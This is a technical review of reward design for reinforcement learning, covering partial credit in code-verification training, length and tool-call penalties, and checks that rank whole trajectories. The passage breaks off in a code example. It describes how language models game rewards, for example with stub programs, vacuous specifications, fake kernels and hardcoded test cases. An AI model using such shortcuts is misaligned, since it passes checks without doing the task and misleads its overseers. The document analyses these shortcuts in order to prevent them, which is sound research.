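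If no response in the group is correct, giving a stub any credit above 0 reinforces it. The size of the credit doesn't matter, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. A single stub among seven failures gets an advantage of about 2.6 whether the credit is 0.01 or 1. Once the model writes only stubs for a task, all rewards in the group are equal, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing more from that task.

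Potential-based shaping doesn't solve this, because it would add the same total to every response in a group, and the algorithm removes that total when it subtracts the group's mean reward.

### Code that builds but does not verify

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose built-in verifier tries to prove that a program meets its specification. The first experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model, 618 training tasks and 265 validation tasks. A program earned 1 if it built and verified, 0.1 if it built but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. Changing the specification or disabling verification also earned 0. The average validation reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

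Tan then read the logged outputs for five validation tasks. One pattern was that the model converged on program templates that built but did not verify, which Tan links to the partial credit. Five tasks are too few to show how common this was, but the average reward of 0.581 limits how much it could have mattered. Even if every unverified program had built, about 53 per cent of programs must have verified to produce that average. The larger problem was weak specifications, which let trivial programs verify.

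Build credit matters more in the next experiment, for which Tan filtered out tasks with poor specifications. The average reward on held-out tasks peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. A model whose programs all built but never verified would earn 0.1, so the final reward doesn't show that any program verified, but the thesis abstract reports it as a verified pass rate of 9.7 per cent. Logging the build and verification rates separately would prevent this confusion.

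In a third experiment, Tan logged separately which attempts built and which verified. A model with 30 billion parameters had up to four attempts per task and saw the verifier's messages after each failure. During training, the share of attempts that built rose from about 5 to 67 per cent, while the share that verified rose from 1 or 2 to about 10 per cent. The share of outputs in an invalid format fell from about 70 per cent to 1 or 2 per cent. The share of tasks verified within four attempts rose from 5 to 31 per cent.

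The model learned little about repairing its programs. Of the 558 logged training runs in which the first attempt failed, only 14 ended in a verified program, and in 293 the model's later edits shrank to nothing or almost nothing. One such edit, an empty method body, built but did not verify, so it qualified for the 0.1 partial credit. The experiment introduced the larger model, the extra attempts and the new reward at the same time, so it can't show which of them caused the improvement.

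### Closing the shortcuts in a staged reward

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, trained models on the reverse task of writing a specification for an existing Dafny program. Their reward adds up over four stages:

- 0.05 if the reward code can extract a Dafny file from the response
- 0.15 if the file compiles
- 0.30 if Dafny proves that the program meets the specification
- up to 0.50 for the share of wrong input-output pairs that the specification rejects

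For a program that finds the largest number in a list, an example of an incorrect input-output pair is the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 with the output 100.

A specification that requires nothing, written `ensures true`, verifies for every program. Under these four stages it would score 0.50, while a serious specification that compiles but doesn't verify scores 0.20. If serious attempts always compile, and those that verify reject every wrong pair, they have to verify more than 37.5 per cent of the time to score higher on average than the empty one. If those that verify reject only a quarter of the wrong pairs, the threshold rises to 71 per cent. On the main test benchmark, even the trained 7-billion-parameter model produced specifications that verified in only 10.4 per cent of samples.

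Huang and colleagues give a reward of 0 to vacuous specifications, including those whose precondition is `false`, which no input can meet. They argue that a model that learned to write them would need many updates to find informative specifications again. The rule applies only to the extreme case, so a nearly vacuous specification that rejects one wrong pair in ten still earns 0.55.

Their ablations, which removed one stage at a time, did not test this rule. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the last stage lowered the share of wrong pairs rejected from 22.2 to 19.1 per cent. Removing the credit for verification raised that share to 29.4 per cent, but the specifications then verified less often than before reinforcement learning. The test pairs are all wrong, so without the proof requirement a specification can score higher on this measure by rejecting everything.

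In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, to write specifications and programs in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The first check that a response fails determines its reward.

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid format | 0 |
| Does not compile | 0.1 |
| Fails a test | 0.2 |
| Does not match the given test cases | 0.1 |
| Specification only restates an algorithm | 0.1 |
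| Fails the final quality check | 0.4 |
| Correct but slow program | 0.5 |
| Passes everything | 1 |

A specification that only restates an algorithm earns less reward than one that fails the tests, even though it has passed them. Wang and colleagues chose the reward for such specifications by recomputing the advantages of recorded training responses. At 0.3, these specifications would have had a positive advantage in groups where nothing passed, so training would have favoured them. At 0.1, their average advantage was negative in every group.

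Further rules close particular shortcuts:

- A test counts towards the required number only if it calls something that the response defines. Otherwise the model could add tests that are always true.
- A test that can't run counts as a compilation failure, so it doesn't earn the credit for a test that ran and failed.
- Copying the test cases into a program, or handling the test inputs as special cases, earns 0.
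- Handing back a faulty program unchanged in a repair task earns 0. It would otherwise keep the credit for the stages it had already passed.
- Using commands that skip a proof counts as a compilation failure, except in two theorem statements whose proofs the task leaves open.

The credit for slow programs had different effects on the two models. In the larger model's run, slow programs rose from 14.5 to 67.4 per cent of correct programs, then fell to 0.4 per cent as fast programs became common enough to give slow ones a negative advantage. In the smaller model's run, slow programs were still 30.4 per cent of correct programs at the end. If slow programs count as failures, the smaller model's success rate in writing programs drops from 77.1 to 44.7 per cent, and the larger model's from 94.8 to 88.0 per cent. A partial credit that suits one model may therefore have to change for a weaker one.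 Recomputing advantages on recorded responses shows which way a new credit value would first push the model, but not how a full run with that value would end.

### Five rewards for generated code

*SpecRL* and *AUXSPEC* add partial credit to a correctness test. *Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) instead compares five rewards, each used on its own to train two diffusion language models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder. These models write code by repeatedly filling in masked text instead of working from left to right. The format reward checks whether the response contains code, and the syntax reward checks whether that code parses. The static-checking reward is the score from Pylint, a tool that looks for likely errors and poor style without running the program. The similarity reward compares the code with a reference solution, and the test reward runs it against test cases.

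The table shows the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and on the harder LiveCodeBench. A problem counts as solved only if three separate responses all pass.

| Reward | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| Format | 65.2 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 8.1 |
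| Syntax | 52.0 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 7.7 |
| Static checking | 67.1 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Similarity | 65.7 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 7.5 |

Static checking ranked first in three of the four columns, and for DiffuCoder each response took 9.4 per cent less time than with the test reward. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the test reward's weak results to how rarely programs earned it. In DiffuCoder's training it stayed near 0 because hardly any program passed. The syntax reward gave DiffuCoder its worst result on LiveCodeBench, which is consistent with the incentive to write valid code that does the wrong thing.

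DiffuCoder scored 11 points higher on HumanEval with the format reward than with the test reward, even though the format reward soon reached almost 1 and then provided little further training signal. Some rewards may have led to higher scores only because they damaged the original model less. The results table doesn't include the models' scores before reinforcement learning, so readers can't tell whether a reward improved a model or just did less damage. The best reward also depended on the difficulty of the training tasks. Similarity did well on easy tasks and mixtures of rewards did well on medium ones, while static checking was the most reliable single reward on hard ones.

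### Charges for length

Models that reason in writing before they answer often write more than they need to, and each token takes computing time. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common form of the length penalty, in which a correct answer of l tokens earns 1 − γl and a wrong answer earns 0. Here γ is a small penalty per token, not the discount factor. The paper reports that adding such a penalty naively often lowers performance, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the question.

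A small length penalty γ per token can still have a strong effect. If every response in a GRPO group is correct, the rewards differ only because of the length penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels γ. A penalty of 0.00001 per token then pushes towards shorter answers as hard as a penalty of 0.0001. On a question that the model always answers correctly, nothing opposes this pressure until some responses become too short to be right.

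Several studies report much shorter output without a loss of accuracy. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) uses the simplest length penalty, truncation, which cuts a response off at a limit. Output shrank by more than 70 per cent, and accuracy was higher than that of all earlier baselines. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much each reasoning step raises the model's probability of the correct answer, and penalizes the less useful steps more. Reasoning became 64.3 per cent shorter on average, and accuracy rose by 5.7 per cent relative to the original model.

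The two papers disagree about why length penalties often reduce accuracy. *Stepwise Penalization* attributes the loss to penalising the whole response without distinguishing necessary steps from redundant ones. *DLER* attributes it to poor optimisation, and combines a simple length penalty with changes to reward normalisation, update limits and the selection of training groups. Its result shows that a simple penalty can work with these changes, but the same penalty may still reduce accuracy without them.

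A length penalty can also remove reasoning that the model needs. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that some correct answers receive disproportionately large penalties, which makes the model less likely to write them. Once answers are shorter than the model needs, accuracy "collapses sharply". The same paper reports that a model could still reach the correct answer with its reasoning cut by 90 per cent, so the safe amount of shortening varies greatly.

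Many designs therefore make the length penalty depend on the question. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes penalties that are gentler on long answers and others that change with the model's accuracy during training. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) penalizes a correct answer according to how far its length exceeds the average of the correct answers in its group, with a factor for the question's difficulty. Because that average changes with the model, the penalty continues to favor shorter answers even when answers are already short.

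That design also gives −1 to a response that exceeds the length limit, compared with 0 for a wrong answer. If a model has an even chance of finishing within the limit and would certainly be right if it did, its expected reward for continuing is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, before any length penalty. Stopping immediately with a wrong answer earns the same reward, and a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward.

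Omitting the length penalty also carries a risk. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), a model trained without the penalty wrote answers that quickly grew longer, while its reasoning stayed about the same length. With the penalty, reasoning and answers grew together, and the answers were shorter. *AUXSPEC* uses a milder penalty that deducts nothing up to 12,288 tokens and then rises to a full point at 16,384. With this penalty, the larger model's average reasoning length on specification tasks fell from about 1,600 to 400 tokens, while the smaller model's rose from about 1,700 to 4,600. Both averages are far below the 12,288-token threshold, so the smaller model had room to reason more.

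### Charges for tool calls and repeated attempts

A penalty for tool calls can teach a model to skip useful checks. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a model answers correctly 80 per cent of the time without running its code and 85 per cent after running it. The check adds 0.05 to the expected reward, so any penalty above 0.05 per call teaches the model to skip it. In a GRPO group where every response is correct, even a tiny penalty favours the responses that skipped the check. The model then learns not to check on easy tasks, and may also stop checking on tasks where it matters.

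Tan's four-attempt experiment used a similar penalty. A program that verified on the first attempt received a reward of 1, and each further attempt, which required another run of the verifier, multiplied the reward for success by 0.75. Success on the fourth attempt received 0.42, still well above the 0.1 for a program that built but did not verify. The average number of attempts on validation tasks fell from 3.86 to 3.14.

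Two features made this penalty fairly safe. It applied only to successful runs and could never lower their reward below that of a failed run. The model also couldn't skip the check, because the environment ran the verifier after every attempt. That second protection is missing when the model decides when to call a tool.

### Staged credit or outcome reward alone

The main argument for staged credit is that a pass-or-fail reward often gives no learning signal. If each of K responses succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

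1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ,

as Tan notes. With eight responses, this is 99 per cent at p = 0.5, 57 per cent at p = 0.1 and only 8 per cent at p = 0.01. In the *AUXSPEC* runs, no response passed in 37 per cent of the larger model's groups for specification tasks and 47 per cent of the smaller model's. Under a pass-or-fail reward, these groups would have taught the model nothing. The staged reward produced differences in 88 and 86 per cent of them.

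A difference in reward is useful only if the output with the higher reward is closer to completing the task. When every program in a group fails, the staged reward may be highest for one that is nearly right or for a stub, and the algorithm reinforces either one equally.

Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TritonRL*, gave no credit for code that only compiles. Their model writes kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, in the language Triton. The correctness reward is the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1: whether the code is a genuine Triton kernel, and whether it gives the right outputs on five random inputs. The first check prevents a model from earning credit by writing a dummy kernel and using an existing library for the actual computation. A second reward, for speed, also requires passing the first check, gives nothing to incorrect code and stops rising once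 the kernel is twice as fast as the reference.

Woo and colleagues found that two other models fine-tuned for Triton, KernelLLM and AutoTriton, produced such fake kernels more often than the models they started from. This supports strict validity checks, but it is weak evidence against partial credit, because KernelLLM learned only from examples, without any reward, and AutoTriton's reward measured correctness. *TritonRL* could also use a strict reward because its model had first trained on about 60,000 worked examples, which makes early successes more likely.

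*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), points out that outcome reward alone gives a lucky guess or invented reasoning the same reward as a sound derivation, because the verifier checks only the final answer. Adding credit for compiling or for a valid format doesn't fix this, since that credit depends on the form of the output and not on how the model reached it.

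Changing the training conditions can make successes more frequent without changing the reward. Ouyang and colleagues revealed part of the reference solution during training and removed it for evaluation. With a random quarter of the tokens revealed, training with the test reward raised DiffuCoder's score from 53.9 to 68.1 per cent on HumanEval and from 14.9 to 16.3 per cent on LiveCodeBench. Both scores were higher than any of the five rewards produced without hints. Revealing more of the solution did not always help, as the HumanEval score was only 53.3 per cent with a random three quarters of the tokens revealed.

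## Reviewing a reward function by comparing whole trajectories

A reviewer can find many specification errors without training an agent. The reviewer writes down a few complete runs, including bad ones, and ranks them as the designer would. The reviewer then adds up the rewards the code would give each run and checks whether the totals give the same ranking. Reading the code line by line is no substitute, because each line describes a single step and the agent maximises the sum of rewards over the whole run.

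### Judging one step at a time

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students, design a reward function for a small task called Hungry Thirsty. The agent moves on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. Drinking at the water removes thirst, which returns with a probability of 0.1 per step. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

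A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for every other step describes the task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97 per cent of the participants added shaping. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 submitted reward functions had the right optimal policy. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53 per cent of these experts' reward functions failed to encode the task.

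Most participants (83 per cent) judged each state by itself, ranking the four states from best to worst and choosing numbers to match. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty and −0.05 for being both. These numbers look reasonable for single states, but they can favour an agent that never eats. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.5 per step. If it leaves to eat, it earns an extra 0.5 per step for about nine steps until thirst returns, or 4.5 in all. It then walks back hungry and thirsty, earning 0.55 less per step than if it had stayed at the water. On the smaller of the study's two grids, the walk takes 3 steps in the easiest layout and 9 in the hardest, so the agent loses 1.65 or 4.95. In the hardest layout, this loss exceeds the 4.5 gained by eating.

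Only 30 per cent of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. The participant who wrote this reward function was one of them and said during the session that an agent might "accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". Despite knowing about the problem, the participant would still have had to add up the rewards for a whole run to avoid it.

### Tuning by trial and error

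Most designers look for errors by training an agent. They pick a reward function and an algorithm, watch what the agent learns, edit the reward and repeat until the behaviour looks right. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92 per cent of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward function this way. Knox and colleagues found the same approach in all eight research groups that described their design process to them for the review of autonomous driving.

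Trial and error tests a reward function only in combination with one algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 versions of the Hungry Thirsty reward and ranked the versions by the number of steps without hunger during training. They then changed one setting, ranked the versions again, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. For 107 reward functions that the participants had written, tau between the rankings from any two of four learning algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

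A reward function that does well in one setting may therefore do badly in another. But the score covers all of training, so it depends on both the quality of the final behaviour and the speed of learning. The low correlations don't mean that the optimal policy changed each time.

The participants also overfitted, choosing reward functions that suited their own algorithm or settings but worked poorly with others. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layout. They retrained agents on all of those participants' attempts with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22, an earlier attempt clearly beat the submitted one with at least one algorithm. One participant had discarded a reward function that scored about 138,000 in favour of one that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

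Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for two purposes. A designer may tune a separate shaping term, since that is part of the learning method, and may correct the outcome reward after an agent's behaviour reveals something new about what the task should measure. If the designer changes the outcome reward only to help the agent learn, any later comparison of algorithms will favour the one used for tuning.

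### The eight sanity checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks that examine the reward function itself, and illustrate them with published reward functions for driving.

| Check | What to look for | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of acting, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers shaped the reward |
| 2. Order of preference | A worse run with a higher return | A crash ranks above staying parked |
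| 3. Risk tolerance | A failure rate that people would not accept | One crash per kilometre |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained agents that the reward favours | A racing car that always keeps to the centre of the track |
| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that no term measures | Passengers' comfort |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same outcome | A collision penalty and a repair bill |
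| 7. Trial-and-error design | Outcome terms tuned to help an agent learn | All eight groups that replied |
| 8. Incomplete description | No stated discount factor, ending conditions or step length | Nine of ten papers examined in detail |

A reward function that fails any of checks 1 to 4 has a fault, while failing any other check is a warning to look more closely. The usual remedy for failing check 1 is potential-based shaping, which guarantees that the shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, but none of the eight shaped reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined in detail had such a guarantee.

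Only check 4 needs a trained agent. The reviewer takes a run in which the agent behaved badly, edits it as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour, and compares the two returns. If the original run scores higher, the reward function probably encourages the behaviour. If the edited run scores higher, the agent may simply not have learned enough.

A reward function can easily fail check 6 when several people add terms to its code. For example, if a collision penalty includes damage to the car and a separate term covers repair costs, the function penalizes the same dent twice. Deleting either term would be wrong, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair term also covers wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty and removing only the part that the repair term already covers.

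### Ranking a crash against a parked car

The preference check compares two runs whose correct ranking is obvious. In Knox's example, a car earns 1 for each step of progress and loses 1 for a crash. A car that drives for four steps and then crashes has a return of 4 − 1 = 3, while a car that stays parked has a return of 0, so the reward function ranks crashing above staying parked.

Knox and colleagues found the same error in published work. They compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten reward functions they examined in detail allowed this comparison, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. The table shows their undiscounted estimates for four of the nine.

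| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Full trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA driving simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Driving round a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway driving | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The CARLA reward adds 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for a crash that completely wrecks the car. The highway reward subtracts 10 for a crash but adds 1 for each step at full speed. Knox and colleagues assume 30 steps per second, so a third of a second of driving at full speed offsets a crash. Both programs penalise collisions, so a reviewer who checked only for a collision penalty would have approved them.

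The estimates depend on assumed speeds and trip lengths, but most of the differences are so large that other plausible values would not reverse the order. One of the seven reward functions was for a racing video game, where a crash harms nobody.

A reviewer should repeat the calculation with the discount factor used in training. Knox calculates that with steps of 0.1 seconds and γ = 0.99, a reward loses 90 per cent of its value in 23 seconds and 99.9 per cent in 69 seconds. A penalty for a crash a minute away then has almost no influence on what the agent does now, even if the undiscounted returns rank the trajectories correctly.

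It also helps to describe in words what the return of a whole run measures. In Knox's example, an agent should reach a goal quickly. With a penalty of 1 per step, the return is the negative of the time taken, as intended. If the agent instead gets a reward of 1 for each move towards the goal, the return counts those moves, which favours going back and forth.

### The failure rate that a reward function accepts

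A reward function can rank three certain outcomes correctly and still favour a reckless gamble, as in the driving task where a safe trip returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The indifference point is the chance of failure at which trying and not trying have the same expected return. If S is the return for success, D the return for the safe default and F the return for failure, it is

q = (S − D) / (S − F).

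In the driving task, q is 10/60, or one in six.

```python
def accepted_failure_rate(success, default, failure):
    # undiscounted returns of three runs, with failure < default < success
    return (success - default) / (success - failure)
```

The gridworld shows why the order alone is not enough. With the recommended magnitudes, the direct route returns 0.90, standing still −1 and the pit −1.02. This order is right, but q is 1.90/1.92, so the agent would accept about a 99 per cent chance of ending in the pit rather than stand still. That may be fine in a toy environment, where a fall does no harm, but for a robot near a staircase the failure penalty would have to be much larger.

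Two of the nine driving reward functions ranked the crash below staying parked. For these two, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which driving scores the same on average as staying parked. The rate for the intersection-crossing reward function is about one crash in six trips, or one every 0.11 kilometres, because each trip is only about 20 metres long. The rate for the other, designed for a car that drives through crowds, is one crash every 1.02 kilometres. Using police-reported collisions for comparison, Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that even under the stricter reward function, driving would score at least as well as staying parked for a driver who crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17.

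In the calculation for the crowd-driving reward, Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −515.71, which mistakenly leaves out the part of the collision penalty that grows with speed. The penalty formula gives about −2,342, and the figure of 1.02 kilometres is based on that value. The printed return would give about 0.2 kilometres.

A designer can also start from an acceptable failure rate and solve for the failure return:

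F = D − (S − D)(1 − q)/q.

If a safe trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and the designer accepts one crash in 10,000 trips, a crash must return −99,990. Penalties this large can cause problems elsewhere in the training code. Knox warns, for example, about algorithms that clip rewards when a collision gives −1,000,000 and reaching the destination gives 1. Clipping them to the range from −1 to 1 would raise the accepted crash rate from about one in a million to one in two.

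Choosing an acceptable rate is hard when the outcomes have no common unit. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing them all in money, and note that governments already do this for deaths. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one expected death at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. If completing a trip is worth 20 dollars more than staying parked, that value implies an acceptable rate of one fatal crash in about 580,000 trips.

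Some designers keep collision penalties low on purpose, because an unskilled agent that faces a large penalty may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that the outcome reward shouldn't depend on how skilled the agent is. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well, or raising the collision penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value. The second approach only works if training continues long enough at the full penalty.

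### Scoring agreement with a human ranking

Checking pairs by hand becomes tedious when a reward function has many weights and changes often. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines many comparisons into one number. A person ranks a set of runs, or at least some pairs of them, and a program ranks the same pairs by return. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau:

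σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only in the ranking by return, and Y is the number tied only in the human ranking. Muslimani and colleagues apply the formula to the driving task, where the safe trip, the parked car, the crash and a gamble that crashes one time in ten form six pairs. The reward function's ranking matches a cautious person's on five pairs and differs on whether the gamble is better than staying parked, so σ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

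Correct potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if the runs in each pair start in the same state, or in states drawn from the same distribution. In Hungry Thirsty, coefficients based on 12 well-chosen runs correlated strongly with those based on 1,200, which suggests that a person may not have to rank many runs.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93 per cent of the time when they also saw the coefficients. However, the ranking behind the coefficients came from the task's own performance measure rather than a person, so it contained no mistakes or changes of mind. The researchers also didn't count the time ranking the runs would have taken.

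In 2026, Muslimani and colleagues ran a harder test, in which 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should land between two flags. This time, one of the researchers had judged pairs of video clips by eye. All 11 participants could see the returns of both runs in each pair, but only six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained with those six participants' reward functions landed on the pad in 63 per cent of test runs, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Since both groups had the information needed to spot a mismatch, the benefit seems to come from having a single score to improve.

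Even with the score, the participants changed the weights 44 times on average. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also developed Soft-TAC, a smooth approximation of the coefficient. An algorithm can learn a reward model by maximising Soft-TAC directly. Reward models trained this way matched or beat those from the standard training method in Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, they captured different driving styles more clearly.

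The coefficient can also compare two reward functions, with one taking the person's place. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used it to test how closely five learning methods recovered the known rewards of three simulated bodies. The paper's new method scored highest on a walker (0.72) and a humanoid (0.63), but on a running cheetah it scored 0.60, below an older method's 0.88. These scores come from runs during training, so they don't cover behaviour that the agents never tried.

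### Distances between two reward functions

Other measures compare the rewards for individual steps and don't need ranked runs. Two reward functions can assign very different rewards and still have the same optimal policies, so subtracting one program's rewards from the other's would not work. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which uses two stages to remove differences that don't affect the optimal policies.

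EPIC first puts each reward function R into a standard form that contains no potential-based shaping:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here s, a and s′ are the step's state, action and next state. The capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and E is the average over those draws. If R contains a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the first average cancels the potential of s′ and the second cancels the potential of s. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over many steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for a perfect correlation, about 0.71 for none and 1 for exact opposites.

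*STARC* (2023) presents a general framework for such distances and shows that EPIC can be written in a similar form. Each reward function is replaced with a representative shared by all reward functions that differ from it only by shaping, and the representative is divided by its size so that scale doesn't matter. The EPIC distance is half the distance between the two results.

Later papers point out practical limits of EPIC. Its random draws combine states that may never follow one another. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward model is inaccurate on such steps because they are unlike any in its training data. A hand-written program may also return meaningless numbers for impossible steps, such as a robot jumping across the room. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adds that an exact calculation is feasible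 only in small environments, because it needs the reward for every possible step. Larger environments require estimates from samples.

EPIC can also miss important differences between reward functions when episodes vary in length. It ignores constants, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't affect a correlation. In the gridworld with a completion bonus of 10, subtracting 2 at every step makes the pit the best destination. EPIC would still give the original and modified reward functions a distance of 0, unless the calculation also includes steps after the end of the episode, where both give a reward of 0. Comparing the returns of whole runs reveals the difference.

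A distance also needs a reference reward function, which a designer writing the first version doesn't have. Distances are more useful for checking that a rewritten program still rewards the same behaviour, or that a shaping term hasn't changed the task. If the original program had an error, a distance of 0 means the new one has it too.

### Reviewers with no training in AI

The person who knows which runs are good is often a domain expert who doesn't write reward functions. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested how well people without AI expertise work with reward functions. Participants saw videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to carry a passenger and charge its battery. Fifteen of them then described the behaviour both as a goal, by listing the facts that should be true at the end, and as a reward function,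 by giving points for taking an action while some fact was true.

Only 18 per cent of the goals were correct, compared with 47 per cent of the reward functions. Many participants had listed facts that were true only partway through, such as the robot holding the suitcase. When new videos highlighted the moments at which facts stopped being true, five other participants got 73 per cent of the goals and 67 per cent of the reward functions right, so the advantage of rewards in the first test came largely from how the videos presented the task. Participants still found rewards harder to write, taking an average of 149 seconds for a reward function and 82 for a goal in the first test.

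Another 15 participants received a correct goal or reward function and chose which of three videos matched it. They were right 93 per cent of the time for goals and 91 per cent for rewards. The task is close to what a reviewer does, and the results suggest that domain experts can help compare whole runs. But the tasks had no randomness and the agents could not get stuck in loops, so participants didn't face the problems that misled the experts in Hungry Thirsty. Rani and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary for such reasons.

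### When people disagree about the ranking

The procedure assumes that trajectories have a correct order. Knox and colleagues list passengers, taxi companies, regulators, pedestrians and local residents among those with a stake in how a car drives, and these groups won't rank every pair of trips alike. The researchers apply the preference check only to pairs whose ranking people broadly agree on, such as a crash and a parked car. This is enough to catch serious errors, as seven of the nine driving rewards failed on a pair whose ranking hardly anyone would dispute.

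Contested pairs should stay out of the calculation, because recording them as ties lowers the coefficient even if the reward function has no fault. For example, if the reward function ranks five pairs as people do and people are divided on a sixth, the coefficient is 1 when the sixth pair is left out and 5/√30, or about 0.91, when it is recorded as a tie.

Even when people disagree about which of two trajectories is better, comparing them can reveal a decision that was built into the code without discussion. Suppose a taxi earns reward in proportion to its progress along the route. A taxi that always stops halfway has the same expected return as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues prefer the taxi that cancels, but a passenger whose destination is within walking distance of the halfway point might prefer the other. The reward function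 scores the two equally, even if the designer never compared them.

People can also agree on a ranking that is wrong. Muslimani and colleagues warn that the coefficient becomes unreliable, and may mislead the designer, if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person wants. Asking for a reason with each ranking can help, since an answer such as "it arrived sooner" may show that the person overlooked a cracked parcel.

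### Runs that nobody thought of

A reward function can pass every comparison in a set of runs and still wrongly favour a run outside it. In the warehouse robot example, if the reviewer compares only the careful run, the run that stops after two parcels and the run that stands still, all three pairs agree and the coefficient is 1. Adding the run that cracks a parcel lowers the coefficient to 0.67.

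The set should therefore contain runs that differ in kind. Muslimani and colleagues collected theirs from agents partly trained on different reward functions, and suggest human demonstrations as another source. A reviewer who has no agents yet can write out runs by hand: one that ends the episode as quickly as possible, one that stands still until the time limit, one lap of each loop that earns a reward, and one that succeeds but causes damage. Each should appear in more than one layout, because a third of the reward functions in the Hungry Thirsty study worked when food and water were in adjacent corners but failed when they were in opposite corners.

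In a small environment, a reviewer can calculate which behaviour a reward function favours. Booth and colleagues did this for each submitted reward function using value iteration, an algorithm that computes the best policy from a complete model of the environment. This calculation isn't feasible for a game like CoastRunners, so a reviewer would have had to imagine a boat circling in a lagoon to include it in the comparison. When training produces a run like that, the reviewer can add it to the set of trajectories, and an automated test can repeat the comparison whenever someone changes the code.

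## Testing reward code before training

Ranking whole runs by hand can reveal that a reward function favours the wrong behaviour, but reward code can also contain ordinary programming mistakes, such as a misspelt field name. Automated tests can find both kinds of error before training starts. The simplest tests take milliseconds and require no knowledge of the task. More elaborate ones need a simulator, a set of runs ranked by preference, or a formal specification.

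### A program with five faults

A programmer has written this reward function for the gridworld:

```python
GAMMA = 0.99
STAY = 0

def potential(state):
    return 0.0 if state.at_goal else 1 - state.distance / 10

def shaping(state, next_state):
    return GAMMA * potential(next_state) - potential(state)

def reward(state, action, next_state):
    r = -0.2 + shaping(state, next_state)
    if action == STAY:
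        r -= 0.1                        # discourage waiting
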